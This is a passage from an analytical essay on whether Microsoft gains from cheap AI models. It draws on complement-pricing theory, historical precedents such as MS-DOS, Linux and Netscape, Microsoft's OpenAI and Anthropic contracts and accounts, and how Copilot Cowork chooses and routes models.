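Suppose that, in the case where the model maker charges 55 per task and the platform charges 10, every cloud is full when customers run 55 tasks. If models became free, customers would want twice as much computing as the clouds could supply. They would bid the price of computing up to 65 per task, and the platform would earn 3,575. Rival clouds could no longer hold down the platform's price, because they would have no room for its customers. An industry-wide shortage therefore gives even a cloud that faces competition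 a strong interest in cheap models, with or without a 27% stake.

Cournot found that when both sellers are monopolists and capacity is short, the theory determines the sum of their prices but not how they divide it. If the platform has room for only 30 tasks, for example, the two prices must add up to 90, but each could be anything from 30 to 60. Cournot thought that this could happen only in an abstract model, since real prices always settle somewhere. A cloud company and a model maker would presumably settle theirs by bargaining, and the contract would matter more than the demand curve.

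Microsoft gains from a shortage of cloud capacity only if Azure is free to raise its prices and the shortage lasts. Azure may have promised many customers fixed prices. Cournot showed that when more of a scarce article becomes available, its own price falls and the price of its complement rises. As Microsoft and its rivals build data centres, they weaken the pricing power that the shortage gave them.

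Treating models and computing power as simple complements also overlooks that the computing needed for each task can change. Cournot assumed fixed proportions, like the amounts of copper and zinc in a kilogram of brass. But a model can become cheaper either because its maker accepts a smaller profit, which leaves the computing per task unchanged, or because the model is smaller, so each task uses less computing. Nadella described replacing a model at Land O'Lakes with one a hundredth of the size, which would need much less computing for the same job.

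If free models needed a tenth as much computing, a platform that could earn only 10 per unit of it would earn 1 per task. Customers would run 119 tasks, so the platform would earn 119, compared with 550 when models were expensive. Real demand may grow much faster than in this example, and it would have to for Azure to gain. Copilot, by contrast, would become cheaper for Microsoft to run.

### Making complements cheap on purpose

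Joel Spolsky, a programmer and former Microsoft product manager, argued that companies deliberately push down the prices of their products' complements. "Smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements," he wrote in *Strategy Letter V* (Joel on Software, 2002). According to *Laws of Tech*, an essay that collects examples of this pattern, *Information Rules*, a 1999 book by the economists Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian, probably influenced him.

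Spolsky thought large companies were paying programmers to work on software they gave away because making a complement cheap would help them sell more of something else. Hardware companies such as Sun and HP paid for free desktop software because people who want a computer also need software to run on it.

Spolsky counted the time and trouble of switching as part of a product's price, even when the product is free. He could move a hard drive from an IBM computer to a Dell, and everything worked. But he kept using his old web browser, even though he preferred a free rival, because he was used to one keyboard shortcut. He concluded that software can easily make hardware interchangeable, but hardware can rarely make software interchangeable.

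AI models are probably easier to swap than office software and harder to swap than hard drives, so it isn't obvious which side of that line they fall on. Most take in text and return text, so a program can send its requests to a different model without much new code. But models differ in behaviour and format, and Sofi points out that a customer may have to test and rebuild its system after a switch.

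The supplier of an essential part can still earn very little if many others can provide it. Sofi cites a World Intellectual Property Organization study which found that Chinese labour received about 1% of the price of an iPhone 7, while Apple received 42%. Apple needed factories to assemble the phones but could replace any of them, whereas the factories had no other customer like Apple. In Sofi's comparison, suppliers of interchangeable models would be in the factories' position.

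Joel on Software also treats Sun's strategy as a failure. Sun sold hardware and supported free software to make software a commodity. But it also developed Java, which made hardware a commodity too by letting the same program run on any machine. Spolsky asked what Sun would have left to sell. The commenter on Ojha's essay saw a similar danger for Microsoft if customers can swap platforms as easily as models.

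In the other failure, Microsoft built the first Xbox games console from standard PC parts, expecting them to keep getting cheaper. Their prices didn't fall as fast as Microsoft had hoped, apparently because competition had already pushed them close to cost. A company gains from a complement getting cheaper only while the complement's price has room to fall. If competition has already removed most of the profit from ordinary AI models, Microsoft has little more to gain from pushing their prices down.

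### MS-DOS and the PC makers

The precedent people most often apply to Nadella is Microsoft's first great success. In 1980 IBM needed an operating system for its new personal computer. Microsoft bought one from a small Seattle company for $50,000 and licensed it to IBM. In PBS's *The Television Program Transcripts*, Bill Gates says that IBM paid a fixed fee of about $80,000 and no royalty. He says the key to the deal was that IBM had no control over Microsoft's licensing to others. He expected other companies to copy IBM's machine, as they had copied its larger computers, and he hoped to sell the operating system to all of them.

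Other companies did copy the PC, which IBM had built in a hurry from parts that anyone could buy. Only one important chip was IBM's own design. Compaq spent about $1 million making a legal equivalent of that chip and sold 47,000 computers in its first year. Dozens of others followed. Gates told the Smithsonian's Allison, in *Transcript of a Video History Interview with Mr. William "Bill" Gates*, that they competed to make the fastest, cheapest and most portable machine, and that prices fell from an early $3,000 to $4,000. Software companies could also write a program once and sell it to owners of every brand, which made the machines more useful.

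Both customers and Microsoft gained. A federal court's 1999 *Findings of Fact* in the antitrust case *United States v. Microsoft* put Microsoft's share of operating systems for this kind of PC above 90% in every year of the previous decade. Falling hardware prices encouraged people to replace their computers often, and each new computer needed a new copy of Windows, the successor to MS-DOS. IBM lost control of the market it had created. Bill Lowe, who had led its PC project, told PBS that IBM still sold a lot of machines but struggled to make money.

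Microsoft got rich from cheap PCs only because PC makers could not choose among several operating systems. Customers wanted Windows programs, of which there were more than 70,000, and developers wrote for the system with the most customers. Microsoft was therefore like the platform in the worked example that could set its own price. Azure, by contrast, has large competitors, and a customer can run the same open-weight model on any of them.

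When Microsoft sold MS-DOS, another copy cost it almost nothing, so nearly all its revenue from an extra PC was profit. Now it has to build data centres to serve more AI customers. Microsoft also owns about a quarter of OpenAI, while it had no such stake in IBM's PC business.

Intel complicates the comparison further, because it kept its pricing power even though its processor was as much a complement of MS-DOS as the rest of the PC. It prospered alongside Microsoft, and Larry Ellison of Oracle told PBS that IBM had in effect given each of them a third of its market value. So when Nadella compared OpenAI to Intel in 2024, he chose the one supplier in the PC business whose product did not become a commodity. Microsoft still did extremely well, which suggests that it could tolerate one strong model maker if the rest of what its customers buy were cheap.

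### IBM and Linux

Two decades later, IBM was itself making a complement cheap by supporting Linux, an operating system that anyone may copy and alter. When Samuelson (2006) examined IBM's reasons in *IBM's Pragmatic Embrace of Open Source*, the company was reportedly spending $100 million a year on Linux and similar projects. Contributions from other companies, including Intel, Nokia and Hitachi, brought the total to more than $1 billion a year. IBM therefore got an operating system for perhaps a tenth of what the companies together were spending on it.

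IBM profited from Linux in two ways. The free operating system lowered the total price of IBM's computers, applications and services, the effect Cournot described. It also gave IBM a common base on which to build products it charged for. Samuelson reports that proprietary software still brought in about a quarter of IBM's revenue and a much larger share of its profit. Campbell-Kelly and Garcia-Swartz (2009), in *Pragmatism, not ideology*, found that IBM gave away its software in the 1950s, had closed it by the mid-1980s and then partly reopened it as the costs and benefits changed.

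It is hard to say how much IBM gained from Linux. eWEEK's *Linux Brings In $1 Billion in Revenue for IBM* puts its Linux revenue for 2002 at $1 billion, while Datamation reported $1.5 billion and said the business was profitable. Neither number shows what IBM would have sold to the same customers without Linux. IBM's spending on Linux is also unclear. The company said it had invested $1 billion, but analysts pointed out in *IBM and Linux* that this covered a division that also worked on AIX, IBM's own operating system.

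This precedent resembles Microsoft's present position in a way that MS-DOS does not, because IBM also depended on a powerful supplier. That supplier was Microsoft, and Linux made IBM independent of its licence terms. Microsoft now depends on OpenAI and Anthropic for much of what Copilot does, and open-weight models and its own MAI models could similarly free it from that dependence. Samuelson thinks there is some truth in each of three explanations for IBM's conduct: it wanted to weaken Microsoft, its business had shifted towards services, and it believed that open development produces better technology.

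The comparison is weaker for how the free product is made. Thousands of programmers can improve Linux a piece at a time, and the licence requires anyone who distributes an altered version to publish the changes. Training a large model takes a lot of computing power in one place, and a company that releases an open-weight model can keep its next one secret. IBM could count on Linux continuing to improve, but Microsoft can be less sure that anyone will keep publishing models good enough to hold down OpenAI's prices. This gives Microsoft a reason to train its own.

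### The browser that frightened Microsoft

In the 1990s Microsoft discovered that a complement can also be a threat. Netscape released its Navigator web browser in December 1994. A browser made a PC more useful, and many people bought their first PC to use the internet, so Navigator could increase demand for Windows. But programmers could also write software that ran inside Navigator, which worked on more than fifteen operating systems. If enough programs needed only a browser, customers would no longer care whether they had Windows.

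Gates saw the danger within months, and in a May 1995 memo he warned his executives that Netscape's strategy was to "move the key API into the client to commoditize the underlying operating system". An API is the set of connections through which a program uses the software beneath it, and the client here is the browser. So Microsoft's leaders were already thinking about commoditization thirty years ago, as something a rival might do to them.

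The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. v. Microsoft*, which sets out the government's side of the antitrust case, quotes other executives making the same point. Paul Maritz feared in April 1995 that Netscape would become a real platform and start "eating 'per PC' revenue" that would otherwise go to Windows or to Microsoft's applications. Brad Chase told colleagues to worry about the market share of Microsoft's own browser, Internet Explorer, even though it was a "no revenue product". The government argued that Microsoft only had to stop any rival browser from becoming popular enough for developers to write for it first, and didn't have to eliminate Netscape.

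Microsoft gave Internet Explorer away and included it with Windows. Netscape lost much of its share of the browser market, and Windows kept its position. Users got a free browser, though the government argued that they lost the benefits of competition between operating systems. Navigator and Java were still some way from threatening Windows. Together they had fewer than a thousand APIs, while Windows 98 had nearly ten thousand.

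Navigator was cheap, but it worried Gates because its 70% share of use could have made it the platform that developers and customers settled on. AI assistants could pose a similar threat. If employees did most of their work through ChatGPT or Claude, and those assistants could use any company's storage and office software, Microsoft's products would become interchangeable, however little the models cost. This precedent suggests that Microsoft has a stronger interest in customers being able to switch between several models than in the models being cheap.

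Microsoft would find it harder to respond in the same way now. It could give every Windows user a browser because each copy cost almost nothing, but every answer from a model uses computing power that Microsoft could have sold to someone else. Its rival model makers also include Google, which could match a price of zero for years, while Netscape had no large company behind it that could do so.

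## What Microsoft's contracts and accounts show

In theory, a company that rents out computing power gains from cheap models, unless it also earns a lot from the companies that make models. Microsoft earns a lot from one such company, OpenAI. On an earnings call in April 2026, according to Neowin's *Microsoft Q3 2026 Earnings*, Nadella listed three benefits of the partnership: Microsoft can use OpenAI's models royalty-free until 2032, OpenAI is one of its large customers, and Microsoft owns part of OpenAI. Microsoft also receives a percentage of OpenAI's revenue.

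Microsoft rents computing power to OpenAI, so it wants OpenAI to use a lot of it and to be able to pay for it. Microsoft can also sell OpenAI's models itself without paying for them, so it shares some of a model maker's interests.

### The agreements with OpenAI

Microsoft and OpenAI have been partners since 2019. They signed a new agreement in October 2025, when OpenAI became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. According to OpenAI (2025), Microsoft then held about 27% of the new company, a stake worth about $135 billion. That implies a total value of about $500 billion for OpenAI. OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power.

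At the time, two of Microsoft's rights had no fixed end date because they lasted until a panel of experts verified that OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence. Until then, Azure would be the only cloud offering OpenAI's models to software developers, and OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue.

An amendment of 27 April 2026 replaced that uncertainty with dates. Microsoft announced these terms:

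- Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive.
- OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud. They still come to Azure first, unless Microsoft cannot support what they need and chooses not to.
- Microsoft stops paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue.
- OpenAI pays Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue as before until 2030, whatever progress its technology makes, but the total cannot exceed a cap.

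Microsoft's announcement gives neither the percentage nor the cap. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) points out that OpenAI already had deals with Amazon's and Google's clouds, so the amendment partly approved what was already happening.

The end of exclusivity weakened one of Microsoft's reasons to want OpenAI's models to stay ahead. When developers could get those models only through Azure, any lead they had over other models brought customers to Azure. Now Amazon and Google can sell them too. Nadella published his essay seven weeks after the amendment, which fits the claim that he was following Microsoft's interest, although he had made much the same argument in 2024.

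The free licence gives Microsoft a reason to want high prices. As an invented example, suppose a customer pays Azure $10 to use an OpenAI model, and the computing costs Microsoft $4. Microsoft keeps the other $6, because it owes OpenAI nothing. If competition halves the price, Microsoft keeps only $1. On such sales, Microsoft loses from a price war just as a model maker would.

The licence also limits what Microsoft can save as a user of models. When Copilot runs an OpenAI model under the licence, Microsoft pays only for the computing, so a cut in OpenAI's prices saves it nothing. Microsoft told investors in April that it was building on OpenAI's intellectual property to lower the cost of delivering its own products. Around the time of its annual report, an executive told staff to use OpenAI's model by default, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft’s AI business is booming*. Copilot's savings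 therefore have to come from cheaper models made by other companies or from models that need less computing.

This will change in 2032, when Microsoft will presumably have to pay for new OpenAI models like any other customer. Its interest in cheap models should grow as that date approaches, and it has a reason to develop alternatives well before then.

### The Anthropic deal

In November 2025 Microsoft announced that it was investing $5 billion in Anthropic. Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing power from Azure and said it intended to buy more. Microsoft therefore expects sales of at least six times its investment, though it has to pay for the chips and electricity needed to supply the computing power.

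Axios' *Microsoft tops estimates as Azure passes $100 billion annually* (2026) reports that Microsoft made a paper gain of $3.2 billion on its Anthropic stake in the quarter to June 2026, which added 33 cents to its earnings of $4.81 per share. A sharp fall in model prices could reverse some of that gain.

But Microsoft also buys Anthropic's models for its Copilot products, and it has not announced a free licence to them like the one it has for OpenAI's. If Anthropic cut its prices, Microsoft should therefore save money, unless its contract fixes what it pays. Microsoft does not publish the price it pays Anthropic or the total it spends on the models.

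### What OpenAI pays

Because Microsoft owns so much of OpenAI, accounting rules treat the two as related parties and require Microsoft to disclose its revenue from OpenAI. Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report for the fiscal year that ended on 30 June 2026, shows $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI, including the revenue share. That was about 7% of Microsoft's total revenue of $331.8 billion.

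OpenAI owed Microsoft $6.0 billion of this when the year ended. The debt isn't evidence that OpenAI was paying late. Microsoft usually asks for payment within 30 to 60 days, and $6.0 billion is less than two months of sales to OpenAI at the next quarter's pace. It is three months of sales at the year's average pace, but OpenAI's purchases were growing quickly, so the average understates sales near the end of the year.

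In the next quarter, which ended in September, Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI reached $10 billion. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, reports that this was about 11% of Microsoft's total and more than it made from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows PC licences and Surface devices. In the previous fiscal year, no customer had accounted for more than 10% of Microsoft's revenue.

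Microsoft does not say how much of the money is rent for computing power and how much is revenue share. The Information's *OpenAI Generated Nearly $6 Billion in Revenue in First Quarter* allows a rough estimate. If OpenAI paid 20% of that revenue, for example, Microsoft would have received about $1.2 billion for the quarter. At that pace, it would receive just under $5 billion a year, about a fifth of the $24.1 billion, and most of the rest is presumably rent.

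OpenAI must have relied heavily on investors' money to pay its bills. Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI averaged $6.0 billion a quarter in fiscal 2026, about as much as OpenAI received from all its own customers in the first quarter of 2026, and OpenAI also has to pay its staff and other suppliers. Its investors expect future profits. If model prices collapsed, they might stop funding OpenAI, and Microsoft could lose rent even if people were using more AI than ever.

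Microsoft expects much more of this revenue. Its commercial backlog, which is contracted revenue from business customers that it has not yet earned, was $678 billion in June 2026. In January, when the backlog was $625 billion, Microsoft told investors that OpenAI accounted for 45% of it. OpenAI's share was therefore about $281 billion, not far below Microsoft's total revenue in fiscal 2026.

The contracts oblige OpenAI to buy the services, but they don't guarantee that it can pay. Microsoft tells investors that it considers possible renegotiation when estimating its backlog. If OpenAI ran short of money, Microsoft might well accept smaller or later payments to keep its largest known customer in business.

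### How analysts reach "around 70%"

Several reports have said that OpenAI accounts for most of Microsoft's AI sales. They rely on a Bloomberg estimate, because Microsoft does not publish its AI revenue for the year. In April, Microsoft (2026) instead published an annual "run rate" above $37 billion, up 123% from a year earlier. A run rate is a company's sales over a short recent period, scaled up to a full year. When sales are growing quickly, it is well above actual sales over the past twelve months.

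Bloomberg therefore estimated the year's sales by assuming that AI revenue kept growing at 123% a year. Where's Your Ed At's *Microsoft disclosures suggest OpenAI sales account for around 70% of FY26 AI* quotes its result, roughly $34 billion for fiscal 2026. The calculation can be reconstructed from the published figures:

1. A run rate of $37 billion a year is $9.25 billion for the quarter to March.
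2. Growth of 123% a year is about 22% a quarter.
3. Working backwards and forwards from March, the four quarters come to about $6.2 billion, $7.6 billion, $9.3 billion and $11.3 billion.
4. These add up to about $34 billion, and $24.1 billion is about 70% of that.

The estimate of OpenAI's share depends on what the run rate measures. If Microsoft multiplied its sales for March alone by twelve, the same method gives about $32 billion for the year, and OpenAI's share rises to 75%. The estimate could also be too high, because some of OpenAI's payments may not count as AI revenue. Nadella said in April that OpenAI buys ordinary computing from Microsoft as well as AI processors. If $4 billion of the $24.1 billion were for ordinary computing, OpenAI's share would be about 59%.

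Bloomberg's more cautious statement that OpenAI accounts for more than half of Microsoft's AI revenue is much safer. It would be wrong only if about $7 billion of OpenAI's payments fell outside that revenue, or if the $34 billion estimate were far too low.

If the estimate is about right, Microsoft's AI revenue from everyone except OpenAI was only about $10 billion in fiscal 2026, or 3% of its total revenue. These are the sales that cheap models are supposed to increase. They may grow quickly, but for now Microsoft earns more than twice as much from OpenAI alone, a company that sells models.

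### What the stake is worth

By June 2026, Microsoft had paid OpenAI $11.9 billion of the $13.0 billion it had promised, and its stake had fallen to about 25%. Microsoft attributes the fall to the recapitalization and OpenAI's other fundraising, and mentions no sale of its own shares. It gives no market value for the stake, but at the October 2025 valuation, 25% of OpenAI would be worth about $125 billion, more than ten times what Microsoft had paid.

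Very little of this appears in Microsoft's accounts. Microsoft values its investment at what it would receive if OpenAI closed and shared out its assets, less its debts, at their book value. That leaves out the hope of future profits, which is most of what makes OpenAI valuable to investors. On 30 June, Microsoft's balance sheet showed $12.0 billion for all its investments of this type, including OpenAI.

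If OpenAI became worthless, Microsoft would have to write off at most about $12 billion on its OpenAI shares, less than a tenth of its annual profit. Microsoft's shareholders would lose far more, because the company's share price presumably reflects the market value of the stake.

This accounting method also produces profits and losses that have little to do with how well OpenAI's business is doing. Microsoft recorded an after-tax loss of $3.1 billion on OpenAI in the quarter to September 2025 and a gain of $7.6 billion in the following quarter. Most of its gain for the year came from the recapitalization, which reduced its percentage of OpenAI but increased the book value of its stake. According to Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* earnings release, the gain in the quarter to September 2026 was only $0.2 billion. None of these figures is a good guide to what Microsoft would lose if models became cheap.

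### Data centres and scarce computing power

In fiscal 2026 Microsoft spent $115.9 billion on property and equipment, up from $64.6 billion the year before and nearly ten times everything it has paid into OpenAI. *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (Bishop, 2026) reports capital spending of $45.2 billion in the quarter to September 2026. Microsoft had forecast more than $50 billion.

Microsoft had also signed leases worth $329.1 billion that had not yet begun, mainly for data centres, with some running for up to 20 years. Customers' commitments are much shorter, averaging about 2.3 years for the commercial backlog. Microsoft is therefore betting that customers will still want its computing power long after their current contracts end.

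That bet could go wrong if models became much smaller and customers' use did not grow enough to make up for it. Microsoft would then be paying for half-empty data centres. It could cut back on chips fairly quickly, since it assumes servers last two to six years, but it would still have to pay for the long leases.

So far Microsoft has had the opposite problem, a shortage of computing power. *Microsoft Q1 FY'26 earnings* (Foley, 2025) reports that in October 2025 Microsoft executives expected the shortage to last until at least June 2026. Nadella responded by turning away young AI laboratories.

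Microsoft's accounts suggest that most of the new capacity went to Azure's customers. The cost of delivering its cloud and server products rose by $17.7 billion in fiscal 2026, which Microsoft attributes to AI infrastructure for customers. The equivalent cost in the division that includes Microsoft 365 Copilot rose by $2.6 billion. Research and development spending rose by $3.1 billion, partly because of computing power. These amounts are only a rough guide, because they include other expenses and Microsoft divides some shared costs between divisions by formula.

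Microsoft does not assign data centres to divisions, even in its internal reports to management. Outsiders therefore can't use its contracts and accounts to check the complaint that Copilot gets chips before Azure's customers do when supply is short.

Microsoft has one very large cloud customer, OpenAI, despite Nadella's view that a cloud business should not depend on a few big customers. In the quarter to September 2026, Microsoft recorded $10 billion of revenue from OpenAI. Azure's total revenue was $33.2 billion, so OpenAI could account for up to 30% of it, depending on where Microsoft records the revenue share. Nadella's wish for many smaller customers makes more sense as a plan to reduce this dependence than as a description of Azure today.

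The shortage gives Microsoft a reason to prefer models that need less computing, whatever their price. If a smaller model lets Copilot do the same work with half as many chips, Microsoft can rent the other half to customers. The saving is worth the rent those chips can earn, which may be well above the cost of running them.

### A ledger of a sharp fall in prices

The table below shows what would probably happen to Microsoft if competition halved the price of leading models within a year. Its starting assumption is that the models and the computing they need stay the same.

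| Source of income or cost | Likely effect on Microsoft | What it discloses | What it does not disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure rent from model makers | A gain if usage grows, a large loss if the makers can't pay | $24.1 billion from OpenAI in fiscal 2026 and $10 billion in the next quarter, both including revenue share; a $30 billion commitment from Anthropic | Profit on this rent; what happens if a maker can't pay |
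| OpenAI's revenue share | A loss, unless usage at least doubles | That it runs to 2030 under a cap | The percentage, the cap and the amount received so far |
| Shares in OpenAI and Anthropic | A loss | About 25% of OpenAI; $5 billion announced for Anthropic | The current market value of the OpenAI stake |
| OpenAI's models sold through Azure | A loss on each sale, perhaps offset by more sales | That Microsoft pays OpenAI no revenue share | Revenue and profit from these sales |
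| Fees paid to Anthropic | A gain | No amount | The prices and the total |
| Copilot's profit margin | A small gain, mostly where it uses Anthropic's models | No separate figure | Copilot's revenue and costs |
| Other customers' use of Azure | A gain if there is capacity to serve them | Azure revenue of $33.2 billion in the September quarter, including sales to OpenAI | How much depends on AI models |

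Microsoft takes a percentage of OpenAI's sales, not its profits, so the effect of lower prices on the revenue share depends on how much usage grows. If OpenAI halves its prices and its customers buy twice as much, Microsoft receives the same amount, even if OpenAI loses money on every sale. The cap could also reduce the effect of lower prices. If OpenAI would otherwise have reached the cap in 2028, lower sales might only delay the last payments to 2029 or 2030. But if OpenAI was never going to reach the cap, Microsoft would never recover the lost revenue.

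The effects differ if prices fall because customers switch to small open-weight models. Copilot would gain much more, since Microsoft could run such models itself with less computing power. But OpenAI would lose sales as well as profit margin, so it would need less computing power and have less money to pay for it. Azure could rent the spare capacity to the companies that switched, but only if they used the smaller models enough to fill it.

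Without separate costs for Copilot and Azure, outsiders can't tell whether Copilot's gain would outweigh any loss at Azure.

### How strong the interest is

OpenAI's payments are the best evidence against the claim that Microsoft wants cheap models. If OpenAI stopped paying, Microsoft would lose about $10 billion in quarterly revenue. Assuming all of that is in Azure's figures, other customers would have to spend about 43% more on Azure to replace it. Azure's total revenue grew by 48% over the past year, so this isn't impossible, but Microsoft would lose about a year of growth. If OpenAI paid half as much, other customers would have to spend about 22% more.

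Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI overstates the loss, because serving OpenAI is expensive. At the 66% gross margin Microsoft reports for its cloud business as a whole, fiscal 2026's sales to OpenAI would produce about $16 billion of gross profit. The actual profit could be far smaller, because that margin includes Office subscriptions, which are probably much more profitable than renting out AI chips, and because a customer as large as OpenAI can usually negotiate a low price.

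Cheap models could plausibly raise Azure's profit by enough to make up for a halving in the value of Microsoft's OpenAI stake, provided that OpenAI stayed in business and went on renting computing power. If the stake fell to half its October 2025 value, Microsoft would take a one-time loss of about $62 billion, slightly less than half of its profit for fiscal 2026. The division that includes Azure made an operating profit of $57.0 billion that year. If an extra dollar of profit every year is worth about ten dollars today, a permanent 11% increase in that division's profit would offset the loss, ignoring tax.

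The accounts therefore suggest that Microsoft benefits if models gradually become cheaper, especially to run, and if it can buy them from several companies. They also suggest that a sudden collapse that left OpenAI unable to pay would hurt Microsoft, at least while OpenAI is committed to hundreds of billions of dollars in future purchases from it. These contracts give Microsoft reason to want OpenAI to keep buying heavily but lose its power to set prices.

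Microsoft has more control over its own costs than over OpenAI's finances. It can make Copilot cheaper to run and less dependent on any one supplier without causing a price war across the industry.

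## What Microsoft has done with its products

Microsoft could try to spend less on AI models in two ways. It could help make models interchangeable for all buyers, which would turn its suppliers' products into commodities and lower prices for everyone. Or it could replace OpenAI's and Anthropic's models with its own MAI models and keep the savings. That may cut Microsoft's costs, but it would not make models a commodity, because OpenAI and Anthropic could go on charging other buyers the same prices.

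The two strategies overlap, because a company that sells the models it builds for itself competes with its old supplier, and even one that doesn't sell them can use them to demand a discount. But a company that wanted models to be a commodity would make its own as easy to replace as anyone else's. Microsoft has done some of this since 2025, but it has also given customers new reasons to stay.

### Foundry and the first Claude models

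Among Microsoft's products, Foundry does the most to make models interchangeable. Customers use this Azure service to choose, adapt and run models from many makers. Its catalogue lists more than 11,000 models, but most businesses will seriously consider only a few, so the terms matter more than the number. Microsoft manages and sells a smaller group of models itself, under a single licence and a single bill. Its catalogue page *DeepSeek-V4-Pro* lists a Chinese open-weight model as part of this group. Customers who have prepaid for processing capacity can also move it between models.

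A customer can therefore drop a model maker in this group without negotiating a new contract. But the prepaid capacity works only for models hosted on Azure, so the same arrangement also gives the customer a reason to stay with Microsoft.

Copilot originally used OpenAI's models. In September 2025, Microsoft added Anthropic's Claude models to Researcher, an agent that writes reports from the web and a company's files, and to Copilot Studio, a tool for building agents (Microsoft, 2025). A customer's administrator had to opt in, and Claude ran outside Microsoft's systems, under Anthropic's terms.

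Microsoft made it easy to switch between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Users of Researcher can pick a model or ask for several reports on the same question, according to Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent*. If an administrator turns Claude off in Copilot Studio, Microsoft automatically moves any agent built on it to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The agent keeps running, though it may not work as well.

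The rules on customers' data made switching between models harder. Microsoft promises to process European customers' data within its EU Data Boundary. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic's models were still outside it, as *The model picker is a data control, not a quality dial* explains, so Microsoft left them off by default for customers in the EU and Britain. A bank in Frankfurt could not treat Claude and GPT as equivalent even if they gave equally good answers. On 5 November Microsoft announced that it was bringing the Claude models in Copilot inside the boundary. The change helps a competitor of Microsoft's own models, so it is fairly good evidence that Microsoft wants customers to have a real choice between suppliers.

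### The MAI models of June 2026

Microsoft announced seven models at Build in June, including its first reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, and others for coding, images, transcription and voice. *Microsoft is reportedly ditching OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models* (Wheatley, 2026) describes MAI-Thinking-1 as a mid-sized model that uses 35 billion parameters at a time and can take in 256,000 tokens at once. Microsoft promoted the model for its low cost.

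Nadella told Stratechery that Microsoft built these models because it wanted to control them "end-to-end" and to have models with a "clean lineage" that it could license to businesses for further training. He said Microsoft avoids distillation, which means training one model on another's output, while improving its own models. But he added that "at the very end" some performance gains come from a form of distillation, and pointed out that Microsoft has all of OpenAI's intellectual property. He did not make clear which models he meant. If he meant the MAI models, Microsoft is partly using OpenAI's technology to become less dependent on OpenAI.

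Microsoft licenses the MAI models through Foundry, which gives customers another seller to choose from, and it also began using them in its own products. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft’s Copilot Cowork Gets Model Choice Plus Usage-Based Billing*, reports that Microsoft was making MAI-Code-1-Flash the default in GitHub Copilot's automatic model picker for individual users. Programmers could still choose another model. The previous default, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was more than a year old, so Microsoft was not replacing one of OpenAI's leading models.

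### Copilot Cowork and Thompson's correction

Copilot Cowork carries out long office tasks, such as comparing thousands of files or preparing slides for a meeting. Microsoft announced it on 9 March 2026 together with Microsoft 365 E7, a new and more expensive subscription for large companies. According to *Microsoft unveils Copilot Cowork agents built on Anthropic’s AI* (Kahn, 2026), the company was trying to calm investors who feared that AI would take business from software subscriptions.

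Microsoft built Cowork on Anthropic's technology. When it opened Cowork to customers in Frontier, its early-access programme, it told them that their work was "not limited by one brand of models", according to *(Co)work in Progress*, Microsoft's running record of Cowork releases (ilyagrebnov, 2026). At the time, however, Cowork's documentation listed only Anthropic's models.

In June, Ben Thompson suggested to Nadella that Cowork's model and harness might come as a package, which would make the model hard to replace. Nadella disagreed. He said that the version he was using was "already mostly defaulted GPT" and that Microsoft used the same harness for GitHub Copilot and its security products. He said the harness would accept models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, as well as any open-weight model. Thompson conceded the point during the interview, but he checked afterwards and noted when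 he published it that Microsoft's documentation still mentioned only Anthropic's models.

Nadella was probably describing a version that customers did not yet have. Foley thinks Nadella revealed Microsoft's plans early. When Microsoft released Cowork worldwide on 16 June, all customers got Anthropic's models, but only those in Frontier could use OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork is now generally available* (2026).

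Cowork's choice of models has since moved closer to Nadella's description. Microsoft added OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models to Cowork in July, so customers can now choose between two leading makers. It has also kept adding new models to Copilot more widely, including GPT-6 Astra in September and Claude Fable 5.2 in November. But Nadella told Thompson that every Microsoft product would offer MAI models and let customers bring their own. The record of Cowork releases, which runs to 24 August, has no entry for MAI models or for customers' own models.

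Thompson's objection was therefore right about the product customers could buy in early June, but Microsoft soon showed that it could use another company's model in Cowork. This is some of the best evidence that Microsoft can separate its harness from a supplier's model.

### Who chooses the model

Cowork's model picker is set by default to Auto, which uses a router to choose the model. A router is a program, often a small AI model itself, that predicts which of the available models would handle a request well enough and can weigh that prediction against each model's price and speed. It might send a request to summarise an email to a small, cheap model, and a request to find the contradictions in forty contracts to an expensive one. The company running the router can improve it by recording which answers users accept and which tasks they have to repeat. Nadella told Thompson that he mostly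 leaves his own tools on automatic, and that training models to route requests is one of the biggest pieces of work at Microsoft.

When Microsoft released Cowork in June, it said that Auto would choose Anthropic's models for visual work such as slides and OpenAI's for detailed research with citations, and would later send everyday tasks to a cheaper model. Only the last of these rules is mainly about cost. The first two treat the models as having different strengths, which is almost the opposite of treating them as a commodity.

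Customers have some control over Cowork's choice of model, but Microsoft makes most of the decisions that affect its cost:

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Which models Cowork offers | Microsoft |
| Which of these a company's employees may use | The company's administrator |
| Which model does a particular task | Microsoft's router, unless the employee picks a model |
| How much effort the model puts in | The employee, starting from a medium setting |
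| How much each task costs | Microsoft, through its price list |

Microsoft advises users to leave the picker on Auto for most work. A badge names the model that produced each response, so users can check afterwards. *The model picker* points out that, with this default, most of the time nobody at the customer's company is choosing a model.

Routing makes models compete for every prompt, as Nadella told investors, but Microsoft chooses which model gets each one, and once it offers its own models in the same product, it is also a competitor. It could send a request to an MAI model that is slightly worse but saves Microsoft money. But it has a good reason not to do this too often, because customers will stop using an assistant that disappoints them.

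Who benefits from a cheaper model depends on how the customer pays. The Copilot functions in Excel, Word and Outlook come with a licence that normally costs $30 per user per month. If Microsoft uses a cheaper model there, it keeps the whole saving unless it lowers that fee. Cowork users need the same licence but also pay for each task in credits that cost one cent each. The number of credits depends partly on the model, so a cheaper model can reduce the customer's bill.

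Routing in Excel can therefore reduce what OpenAI and Anthropic earn without making AI cheaper for Microsoft's customers. In Cowork, routing can put pressure on the model makers' prices in a way that customers notice.

### The plan to use DeepSeek

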